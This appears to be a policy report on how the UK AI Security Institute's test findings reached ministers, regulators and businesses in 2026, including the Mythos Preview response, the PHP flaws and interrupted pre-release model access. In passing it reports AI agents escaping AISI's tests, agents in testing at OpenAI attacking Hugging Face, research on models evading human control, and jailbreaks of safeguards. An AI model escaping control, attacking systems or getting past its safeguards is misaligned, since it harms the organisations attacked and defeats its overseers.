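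The NCSC gave its most useful, and narrower, warning in spring 2026, when it told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a flood of urgent software fixes, in case people began to discover flaws much faster. It has also pointed out that using AI to find flaws helps only if an organisation has the staff and procedures to deal with them, according to Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*. The PHP flaws came to light about five months after the patch-wave warning. Any organisation that had used those months to list its software and decide who would install urgent fixes was better prepared to respond quickly.

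## How warnings reach ministers, regulators and businesses

AISI cannot order anyone to act on its findings, so each finding has to reach a developer, minister, regulator or business that can act on it. Some routes leave a public record, such as a letter or an answer to Parliament. For others, the only evidence that they exist is that officials say so, and outsiders therefore cannot judge how well they work.

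### Routes inside government

The most direct route for a warning is from AISI to the developer. *Our 2025 year in review*, by AISI's director at the time (Beaumont, 2025), reports that testing biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. A developer can usually repair its own product without anyone's permission, and both companies have fixed weaknesses that AISI found.

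The route to government departments is less clear. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives ministers data showing that models have improved, but the government did not intend the report to make policy recommendations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Ministers have to get advice on how to respond from elsewhere.

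AISI also advises officials in private. In 2025 it held "multiple exercises and briefings" for security agencies and other parts of government, according to Beaumont, to help them prepare for new capabilities and work together more quickly in a crisis. He did not say who took part, what the scenarios were or whether anyone changed a plan afterwards. There are good reasons to keep the scenarios secret, but the public evidence for the exercises is mostly his own statement.

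The prime minister's AI adviser used to give warnings a more direct route to ministers. Keir Starmer's government gave the post to Jade Leung in August 2025, while she was AISI's chief technology officer. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* says she reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Leung has since stepped down, and it is unclear whether anyone held the post in late November 2026, when AISI wrote to Burnham about the risk of losing control of AI.

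That letter is the best-documented case of a warning reaching the top of government. AISI sent it on Sunday 29 November, according to Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026). The next day Burnham read passages aloud to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other parliamentary committees, and asked AISI to publish the letter. He also asked it to propose international standards before the next meeting of the G20 group of large economies, in Miami.

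It is hard to tell how much of this the letter caused, because the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had come to light three days earlier and Burnham had already telephoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday. Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought Burnham had become "truly exercised" about AI only after both the attack and the letter, and that this reflected poorly on him. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that Burnham admitted to the committee that he had needed persuading to put an AI minister in the Cabinet, and said he was now extremely relieved that he had done so.

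Once a warning turns into an emergency, the lead department takes charge, and COBR can bring in others. Burnham said the government had been ready for an attack like the one on the Department for Work and Pensions and had put "a well-rehearsed plan" into action, but 10 Downing Street did not mention COBR in its account of the response. COBR is best suited to an attack already under way, because ministers then have urgent decisions to make. It is less suited to a test result for an unreleased model, because nothing has gone wrong yet and the finding may concern a dozen lead departments or none in particular.

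In February 2026 an MP asked what mechanisms were in place to coordinate preparations across government for a loss of control over AI. In an answer dated 5 March, Narayan described AISI's research into whether models could evade human control, and its funding of outside research, but named no department, committee or official responsible for coordination. Officials can use such research to estimate how likely an agent is to escape, but they also need to know who should contact the cloud company if one does. That autumn the government decided to plan for such incidents and to fund a unit to handle them, which suggests that coordination had been lacking.

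### The response to Mythos Preview

The warning that followed Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview left an unusually full public record:

| Date in 2026 | Action | Evidence that recipients changed what they did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model, which AISI has tested early | Not applicable |
| About 11 April | Narayan reveals AISI's main finding | The minister says the government has acted, but not how |
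| About 13 April | AISI publishes its results | Ministers cite them two days later |
| 15 April | Two ministers write to business leaders | No count of businesses that acted |
| 22 April | Financial firms and authorities meet | The group says the sector is prepared |
| 15 May | The Treasury and two regulators issue a joint statement | No new requirements |
| June | The financial group publishes guidance | None given |
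| 9 July | The governor of the Bank of England reports to MPs | Many firms are using AI in their defences |

The finding reached ministers quickly. Before AISI had published anything, Narayan called Mythos Preview the most capable model the institute had evaluated for hacking and said, "We've taken action based on our findings", according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*. The minister later clarified that the simulation the model had completed covered only a corporate network.

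The letter of 15 April, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), came from Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister. They asked every business leader to discuss cyber risk regularly at board level and rehearse the response to a serious attack. They also asked businesses to obtain Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic precautions, to follow NCSC advice and to join its Early Warning service, but none of the letter's requests was compulsory.

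Kendall and Jarvis acknowledged that these were the same precautions the government recommended against conventional attacks. The advice was reasonable, since most successful attacks exploit simple weaknesses, as the AI-assisted attacks of the autumn mostly did. But a company that already had the certificate would have learned little about what to change. The ministers also gave water companies and bakeries the same instructions, set no deadline and did not ask anyone to report back.

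The more specific advice came from the NCSC, which had recently published a joint article with AISI on how defenders could use frontier AI and prepare for attacks that used it. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* also directed companies to an NCSC article on why defenders needed to be ready. This division of labour makes sense given AISI's knowledge of what the models can do and the NCSC's knowledge of how companies protect themselves.

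A week after the letter, Jarvis announced a voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge and £90 million to strengthen cyber defences, including help for small and medium-sized businesses. Signatories to the pledge would make cyber security a board responsibility, join Early Warning and require Cyber Essentials across their supply chains. Baroness Lloyd, the cyber minister, had already written to the heads of more than 180 leading businesses to encourage them to sign, according to the Cabinet Office's *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government*.

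The larger response, a National Cyber Action Plan, took much longer. Kendall and Jarvis had promised it "shortly", and Jarvis then promised it for the summer. By the end of November the government was planning to publish it on 9 December, almost eight months after the letter. The change of prime minister in July may explain part of the delay.

Some businesses seem to have reacted. Vickers (2026) reported in *Mythos And AI Hacking* that some of NCC Group's more sophisticated clients had asked the cyber security company to replicate something like Mythos Preview's abilities so that they could test their own systems. The clients may have been responding to Anthropic's announcement rather than to the ministers. British high street banks could not use the model itself because talks with Anthropic about access were still going on.

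### The response in finance

The Bank of England already had a forum for this kind of warning, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which it runs with the trade body UK Finance. Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reported that the group said after a meeting on 22 April that the industry was prepared for the risks from frontier models. This is weak evidence of readiness, since the industry was largely assessing itself two weeks after the announcement.

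On 15 May the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) jointly told firms that current models could already outperform a skilled human hacker while working faster and at lower cost. The statement, which the FCA published, added no new requirements, according to Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026), but it did show firms how the authorities expected them to apply existing ones. Financial regulators can demand answers from the firms they supervise, so such a statement puts more pressure on a bank than an open letter puts on an ordinary business.

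Parliament's Treasury Committee asked for an account of all this on 25 June. The Bank's governor replied two weeks later in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (Bailey, 2026). Bailey dated the group's discussion with the NCSC and AISI to May, so either the group met them twice or one of the dates is wrong. The group also ran a webinar and, with the NCSC's help, issued guidance in June.

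Bailey was more cautious than the industry had been in April. He told MPs that regulators were considering whether firms' ability to recover from an attack was still good enough. One option was a "bare metal rebuild", in which a firm reconstructs its systems from nothing in an isolated environment. Another was a stand-in facility to keep a minimum service running. The Bank was also adding AI scenarios to its tests of the financial system, with more attention to attacks that hit several firms at once.

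He said many firms were already using the latest models available to them to strengthen their defences. That is the clearest statement that firms had changed anything, but outsiders cannot check it because, according to Bailey, the evidence about individual firms was confidential. When the committee asked who was leading, Bailey said regulators, government and security agencies shared responsibility. A footnote identified the Treasury as the lead department.

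One warning did not go through AISI. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed, at Bailey's request, to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, on weaknesses that Mythos had found in the financial system's defences.

### Four months or 4.7

Kendall and Jarvis told businesses that AISI judged frontier models' capabilities to be doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. In May, AISI published its own estimate of 4.7 months and did not explain the difference.

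Rounding does not explain the ministers' figure, because AISI's estimate of 4.7 months would have rounded to five. AISI made that estimate in February, so the ministers' figure may have allowed for Mythos Preview, which had since far exceeded the trend. METR's data on software tasks implied a doubling time of 4.2 months without that model and four months with it. Alternatively, someone may have used the shortest doubling time in AISI's range, 4.1 months. Both explanations are guesses, and the public record does not show whether either is correct.

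The difference between doubling every four months and every 4.7 months is fairly small over a year. The first multiplies a time horizon by eight and the second by almost six, while doubling every eight months multiplies it by less than three. The letter also gave businesses a faster rate about a month before AISI published one, which was useful to anyone still planning around eight months.

The ministers' wording was a bigger problem than their arithmetic, because it left out the limits of AISI's finding. AISI had measured the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete 80% of the time in one set of tests. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that "frontier model capabilities" were doubling, which a company's board might easily take to mean that AI was becoming twice as good at everything, or that attacks were becoming twice as likely.

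### The PHP flaws

The flaws in the programming language PHP tested the system over days rather than months. They could let an attacker take control of a web server without a password, and PHP runs on almost 70% of websites. People learned of them at very different times:

| Who | When they learned of the flaws | Notice before the fix came out |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers at the companies Calif and Wiz | Mid-August | Nine or ten weeks |
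| The NCSC | The week of 12 October | Three to nine days |
| Most organisations | 21 October | A few hours at most |

AISI does not appear in the public accounts of the discovery. Calif's researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz's used that model and others, according to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered hackers exploit PHP flaw as Europe takes government websites offline*. OpenAI then spent about two months helping PHP's developers prepare a fix, and briefed the NCSC the week before the flaws became public. Britain's early notice therefore depended on OpenAI's decision to brief the NCSC.

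The PHP Foundation had planned to release the fix on Thursday 22 October. Details leaked onto online forums, and on the Tuesday Calif accidentally published a video of a working attack. The foundation brought the release forward to 3pm British time on Wednesday. In the ten hours before the announcement, the internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts on its network to exploit the flaws. It saw tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes and hundreds of thousands within two hours, according to LBC's *Websites around the world taken offline after AI finds ‘critical’ security flaw*.

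The NCSC told organisations to install the fix, or to consider taking their websites offline if they could not install it immediately. Lloyd told the House of Lords that 32 government services were offline by Thursday and four were partly unavailable, according to LBC's *Thirty-two Government services offline amid PHP cybersecurity issue*. She said this was mostly a precaution. Oxford and Edinburgh councils also took their websites down, as did the Office for Budget Responsibility, six days before the Budget.

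This is much stronger evidence that a warning changed behaviour than anything that followed Mythos Preview. The NCSC could name the software, point to a fix and offer an alternative to anyone who could not apply it. In their April letter, ministers had described a growing danger and left businesses to work out what it meant for them.

No fix existed yet, but the government could use its few days of notice to find out where it was using PHP. VimalRaj Sampathkumar of the software company ManageEngine said in Professional Security's *Security issue affecting PHP* that finding all the affected systems, including forgotten websites, can be harder than repairing them. Most businesses had to start that search when attackers were already looking for vulnerable systems.

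Telling more organisations in September would have given them more time, but it would also have made an earlier leak more likely, before anyone could repair the flaws. The secret got out early even though few people knew it, which is a fair argument for telling only those who can do something useful with it.

There had been a much earlier chance to fix the weakness. The PHP Foundation said people had known about it since at least 2024, and blamed the delay on its security team's decisions and lack of resources, according to AP's *Rush is on to patch a software vulnerability*. The foundation needed enough people and a process that recognised how serious the weakness was, rather than better detection.

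The government also advised households on 23 October to keep three days' worth of bottled water and food at home, and said the PHP problem showed why (*UK tells public to keep three days' emergency supplies at home*, 2026). In early December, Narayan advised people to open a second bank account. Such advice helps people cope with a successful attack but doesn't help prevent one.

### From 50 days to eight

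Narayan's claim that the government had cut the time to fix weaknesses from 50 days to eight gives a flattering picture of how quickly it could repair a flaw like this one. The figures come from a press release of 26 February 2026, which predates both Mythos Preview and the PHP flaws. They cover only the Domain Name System, the internet's address book, where a weakness can let an attacker send visitors to a fake website. For other cyber vulnerabilities, the time fell from 53 days to 32, according to the government's *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession*.

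The 32-day figure is therefore the better guide to flaws in software such as PHP, though it is a median, so half of the repairs took longer. The improvement is real, and the service checks about 6,000 public bodies. But attackers were trying to exploit the PHP flaws within hours, and departments met that deadline partly by switching services off.

Old systems make repairs slower. Vickers reported that, on average, 28% of central government departments' systems were "legacy" technology in 2024, up from 26% a year earlier, and that the share reached 50% in some NHS trusts and 70% in some police forces. Frontier models can help with the backlog. Two government pilots had used them to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities by October, according to ITPro.

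But finding flaws faster also gives staff more to repair. Bailey warned that installing many fixes in a hurry could itself cause errors and outages, even if nobody attacked. Shortening repair times therefore helps only if staff still have time to check that the repairs work.

### Parliament as a channel

Parliament cannot make AISI's findings binding either, but it can force a public explanation. Without the Treasury Committee's questions, much less would be known about how financial regulators responded to Mythos Preview.

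This channel is slow, though. The committee also wrote to the NCSC on 25 June (Treasury Committee, *Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre*, 2026). The NCSC's reply is dated 16 July, and the committee published both letters almost seven weeks after that, on 2 September (Treasury Committee, *Correspondence from the National Cyber Security Centre to the Chair*, 2026). Parliament's summer recess accounts for much of that gap, but AI models keep improving during the recess.

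The Business and Trade Committee had trouble getting a meeting with AISI, which it requested in July for its inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), complained on 7 September to Henry de Zoete, by then AISI's director, that AISI had not confirmed the request for almost two months. AISI had finally offered a date during the party conference recess, when the MPs would be away. Byrne asked for a reply by 15 September.

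AISI spent part of that summer dealing with agents that had escaped from its own tests, and an inquiry about jobs may not have seemed urgent by comparison. But because much of AISI's work is secret, questioning by MPs is one of the few outside checks on it. An institute of its size should be able to arrange a meeting in less than two months.

MPs have also questioned what the testing achieves. When Narayan described AISI's work as part of Britain's approach to AI in the Commons on 20 May, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds replied that the institute's pre-release testing had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than three million sexualised images. She raised the idea of mandatory vetting before release. Her example was not a catastrophic risk in the sense used here, but the same objection applies to those risks, because a developer can release a model whatever AISI finds.

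### Whether findings should trigger action automatically

None of the government's public accounts of its response to Mythos Preview describes a test result that would require anyone to act. In March, answering the question about loss of control, Narayan said the government would legislate if evidence showed serious gaps, but he didn't say what evidence would be enough. Plans for responding to an attack in progress are more definite. The Department for Work and Pensions had one ready, and the NCSC's advice on PHP was in effect a simple rule to fix the software or consider switching the website off.

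The government could extend this approach to test results by setting a fixed trigger. For example, it could decide in advance that when a model first takes over a simulated company network, the NCSC will brief operators of essential services within a week, and every lead department will report on its sector's readiness within a month. If this hypothetical rule had existed when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the briefings would have been due by 14 April and the reports by early May.

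The main argument for such a rule is speed. On AISI's trend, models' time horizon for hacking doubles every 4.7 months, so it grows by about a third if ministers take two months to agree on a response. A rule also makes it harder to put off an awkward decision and gives MPs a deadline to check. It would have covered every sector, too. Finance responded to Mythos Preview in an organised way because it had a forum and strong regulators, but Bailey pointed out that banks also depend on energy and telecoms companies.

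Some people outside government also want binding rules for developers. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the data company Datactics, told ITPro that AI companies should have to meet documented standards before their systems go into use, because they had not shown they would behave responsibly without regulation.

One argument against fixed triggers is that the same model can fall on either side of a threshold depending on its token budget. AISI has said that its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold, or how well its test results carry over to defended systems. Officials may also relax about a model that scores just below a threshold, or one that is dangerous in a way nobody thought to test. The government could not have learned from any hacking score that it should look for flaws in PHP.

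Developers give AISI access to unreleased models voluntarily, so a company that expected a high score to delay its product might stop sharing models or share a weaker version. Repeated false alarms would also be disruptive if organisations shut down services each time.

Most of these objections are much weaker against a rule that binds only the government. An unnecessary briefing takes up a few days of some officials' time and poses little risk to developers. Ministers would still have to decide what to do next, but by a known date. A rule that blocked the release of any model above a certain score could prevent more harm, but it would need far more reliable tests and a legal power that AISI does not have.

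## Access to unreleased models and its interruption in 2026

AISI can test a model before release only if the developer agrees to share it. In September 2026 Anthropic withheld one model, and the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold others. Ministers got access restored through diplomacy within weeks, but Britain still has no legal right to it.

### What developers have agreed to share

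AISI gets much more access than a paying customer. Developers have given it early checkpoints of models such as Claude Opus 5, so testing could begin before the models were finished. They have also let AISI switch off the filters that block hacking requests.

Some developers also share information about their safeguards. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes work that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in October 2025, in which AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the companies' defences and helped strengthen them. Testers who know how a filter works can target its likely weak points instead of guessing where they are.

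None of this creates a legal duty, so if a developer refuses access or sends a model late, AISI can only object. In 2024, MPs on the science committee were concerned by reports that AISI could not get some of the pre-release access developers had agreed to at Bletchley Park, according to Computer Weekly. There is also no agreed standard for how much access is enough. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining it.

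By July 2026 access had improved. Narayan told Parliament that AISI was receiving recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Access to other companies' models is harder to confirm. When an MP asked in January whether AISI had received the latest models from xAI and Meta, Narayan replied that the government did not give a "running commentary" on testing. A developer could therefore stop sharing models without the public knowing.

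### Why testing should start before release

If AISI finds a way past a model's safeguards before release, the developer can repair them before anyone outside the company can misuse the model, and the NCSC can prepare advice. If testing starts on release day, attackers can use the model while AISI is still testing it. Earlier testing also gives defenders more time before open-weight models catch up, which has recently taken four to seven months.

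But a model can do harm before its release. For example, if a developer's staff start using a new model on 1 April, AISI receives it on 1 June and customers get it on 1 July, AISI can start testing a month before the release, but the model has already been in use inside the company for two months. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing at OpenAI. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues for this reason that safeguards must cover what developers do with advanced models internally.

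LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that in October OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon told MPs the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because "it didn't refuse enough". This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes cancel a launch on safety grounds. But any scheme tied to release dates might never reach such a model, even though the company had built it and was running it.

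### From the June directive to the October reversal

On 2 June 2026 the White House published an executive order that set up a voluntary arrangement giving the US government access to the most capable models before any other partner. A classified threshold determines which models the order covers. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. According to RUSI, Anthropic cut off all its customers, including Americans, to avoid difficulties in complying.

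Lutnick cited national security. The underlying disagreement between Anthropic and the government was over a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. In a Lords debate on 16 June, a peer said that Anthropic had been given less than 90 minutes to comply. The minister replied that AISI had tested both models before their release.

The US government lifted the restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* noted that Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government more early access. It is unclear whether AISI itself lost access in June, but by 25 July it was running Mythos 5 in its hacking tests.

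AISI's own difficulties began on 1 September, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved organisations in the United States. It was the first Anthropic model that AISI had not been able to evaluate before release. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a Commons committee that no organisation outside the US had access, so Anthropic had not singled Britain out. Anthropic said when it announced the model that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad as soon as possible.

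On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. According to Business Standard, a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Ministers never publicly confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

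A senior American official told Politico that the US government wanted to review the models and secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. The official also said "they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The security argument has some merit, because a model good at finding software flaws is most dangerous before anyone has repaired them. However, British and American hospitals run much of the same software, so giving one country a head start leaves the other exposed for longer.

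The claim about every new model is also hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before that model's release only weeks earlier. American agencies may have finished with Astra first, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested. British officials told the Financial Times that Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 pointed to a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*.

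Narayan announced on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He said ministers had worked to retain access, both at a gathering of AI developers hosted by King Charles at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*). Asked whether the access would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but that he was very confident AISI would be able to test the latest models (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

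Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whereas the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI provided better evidence on 23 October, when it published test results that included Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

There was no public sign of another interruption by early December, but the government had in some ways become more dependent on the same companies. The October Budget's biosecurity programme came with up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026).

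### What AISI missed

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days. That is the time between Politico's report of the request and The Telegraph's report of its reversal. The gap for individual models was different:

| Model | Launch | Tested by AISI before release? | Time from launch to AISI's results of 23 October |
|---|---|---|---|
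| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No | 52 days |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly not | 31 days |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not | Not among the models covered |

AISI must have had the first two models for some time before it published, so it waited less than 52 days for the first and less than 31 days for the second. But it would normally have started work before the launch, and the table doesn't include the pre-launch time it lost.

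The interruption had little effect on AISI's understanding of how fast capabilities are growing. If models' time horizon for hacking doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by about a fifth in the 41 days between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and Narayan's announcement. More importantly, AISI lost the chance to find weaknesses while the developers could still fix them privately. This mattered less for Mythos 5.1, which only approved American organisations could use, than for the models launched on 22 September.

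De Zoete defended AISI's position in his letter to the committee by pointing to its test of GPT-6 Astra. He wrote that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it examine models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps". This defence is reasonable for capability, because leading developers tend to reach similar levels within months of each other. It is much weaker for behaviour, which varied widely even between Anthropic's own models in AISI's simulated hacking challenges, so ministers could not have learned from a test of Astra how Mythos 5.1 would behave.

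If AISI misses a model before release, it can still use the model like any other customer once it is on sale, which is enough to test whether the safeguards hold. It cannot see what the model would do without the safeguards unless it breaks them or the developer helps. AISI could not use Mythos 5.1 even as a customer. It could have studied Fable 5.1 as a partial substitute if that is the same model with more safeguards, just as Fable 5 was Mythos 5 with more safeguards.

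AISI can also test open-weight models without anyone's permission, but these models trail the best closed models by months, so testing them gives no early warning of what the next models will be able to do.

Allied institutes could share what they find. In October, Britain and Canada agreed to hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, explore coordinated testing, and use Five Eyes intelligence channels for sensitive information, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. But Canada had no access to Mythos 5.1 either. CAISI was the ally best placed to help, but it is part of the US government, which had asked for the models to be withheld.

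### What the government has promised and introduced

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the government made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech. Rough (2026) found in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that the government had introduced no such legislation. The closest measure was the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which gave ministers powers to make regulations on AI safety, mainly about illegal AI-generated content. Ministers had not used these powers by mid-October.

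Narayan told MPs on 8 July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. Since then, ministers have added a clause on AI incidents to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but it does not entitle AISI to see unreleased models. When Burnham warned of a "dangerous tipping point" on 30 November, he asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but 10 Downing Street did not announce any requirement to accept it.

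MPs want to go much further. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which de Zoete had written to under its previous name, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee identified ten gaps in the UK's safeguards, including the lack of a statutory power to obtain models and weak controls on their use inside companies. It called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session.

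The committee also wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training, and delay or prohibit a model's deployment. Developers would also need a new assessment whenever a system's capabilities, safeguards or use changed materially. Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* sets out these proposals.

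### Whether UK law could reach an unreleased American model

Parliament can pass a law that applies to a company in San Francisco, but enforcing it there is harder. The committee acknowledged that US and Chinese companies, which it described as "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach", develop most of the leading models.

Britain's main leverage is access to its market. A law could bar a company from selling a model to British customers until a regulator had tested it. A developer that wanted to launch everywhere on the same day would then have a reason to hand the model over early. The more the company valued its British sales, the stronger that reason would be. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) judged in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that Britain lacked both the US's direct influence over the industry and the EU's power to shape markets.

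Such a law would have little effect on a model that a company used only internally or sold only in America, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos 5.1. Google DeepMind is probably the easiest leading developer for Britain to regulate because it is based in London, but its parent company is American too.

A conflict with US law would be harder still. If Britain required a developer to hand over a model and the US prohibited it, the developer would have to break one country's law, and the US government has far more power over the developer's assets and staff. The White House's September intervention was only a request, yet Anthropic appears to have followed it. A British testing law in force that month might therefore have delayed the UK launch of Opus 5.5 without getting the model to AISI any sooner.

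A developer's home government has a much better chance of getting access to unreleased models. On 18 November California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations for mandatory independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, and for a power to order an emergency shutdown (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)). These were only proposals, but they would apply where several of the leading developers work. British ministers could seek an agreement to see the test results, although the US government might object to that as well.

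### The choices

The best argument for keeping access voluntary is that developers may share more with a research body than with a regulator. RUSI found that AI companies were reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it regulates them, even though the EU's AI Act lets the office request information and evaluate models. AISI has done all its testing without these powers. After the September interruption, ministers recovered access faster than Parliament could have passed a law.

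The best argument against relying on goodwill is that it does not settle what happens when AISI and a developer disagree. In the June debate, a peer said AISI had found ways round the safeguards of both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including weaknesses that might yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released Fable 5 regardless. The minister did not dispute this and said the government had advised companies on how to protect themselves. By late 2025, AISI had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested, so releasing a model with known weaknesses is not necessarily reckless, but it was Anthropic that decided how much risk to accept.

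Both companies have since promised to respond to British warnings. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reported that Duff Gordon told MPs OpenAI could halt a model's training or release if it controlled the model. Anthropic's representative, Lord Booth-Smith, said the company would withdraw a model if AISI or the intelligence agencies presented convincing evidence that it was dangerous. Anthropic would presumably decide what counted as convincing. Both men also said their companies do not always control models that other businesses host.

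Statutory testing would give an elected government the final say over what is sold in Britain and would cover developers that now choose not to cooperate. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, adds that a country building its public services and economy on a few American and Chinese products needs to know they meet minimum standards. The committee's plan for a separate regulator partly addresses the worry about trust, since AISI could remain a research body. Companies might still hesitate, though, to show AISI anything that could reach the regulator.

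The main argument against compulsory testing, which Reynolds made, is that companies might keep their models out of Britain. They might also send only what the law required. The law would be difficult to draft too, because one that covered only the basic model could miss dangers that appear when an agent has tools, login details and internet access, as the agents in AISI's July tests did. Compulsory testing looks most useful when a developer is free to cooperate but unwilling, and least useful in a case like September's, when the obstacle was the US government.

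An international agreement could cover what national laws cannot, including the use of models inside companies in several countries. Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at a summit in November 2027. One of its four aims is to let independent experts check how developers manage risks. The committee went further and asked ministers to assess options for a treaty, but warned them not to delay safeguards at home.

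The obvious obstacle is Donald Trump, who in September dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". An agreement without the US would leave out the government that interrupted AISI's access. It would also be slow, because the summit is almost a year away and countries would then have to implement the compact. In April ministers also planned to work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Working with these countries would be easier to arrange, and they could bargain for access together, but none of them could order an American company to hand over a model.

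More domestic capability would reduce Britain's dependence on its partners. After the June directive, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned in *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* that Britain risked having its access to critical technology cut off "at the whim of its partners". Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, told the Lords that the institute could lead a team to train a British model for millions of pounds rather than billions of dollars.

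To learn what the most capable models can do, AISI needs one that is about as capable. A British model several months behind the leaders would add little to what AISI could learn from an open-weight model, which it could download for free. A cheap model would therefore do little for early warning, though it might serve hospitals or government offices well. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey think it is all but impossible for Britain to compete head-to-head with the US and China, given the money, infrastructure and talent those countries have invested.

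The government has put most of its money elsewhere. In June it was investing £1.6 billion in British AI, including £1.1 billion in hardware, aiming to produce technology that other countries cannot do without. If American developers came to depend on British chips, a future minister could use that dependence to bargain when access to their models was in doubt. This could take years and might not work.

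Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that a quicker way to make AISI harder to ignore is to help British testing firms build on Inspect, AISI's free testing software. Other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the US, already use it. Supporting these firms would give AISI influence that does not depend on seeing every model first, but it would not replace that access, because the firms would also need models to test.
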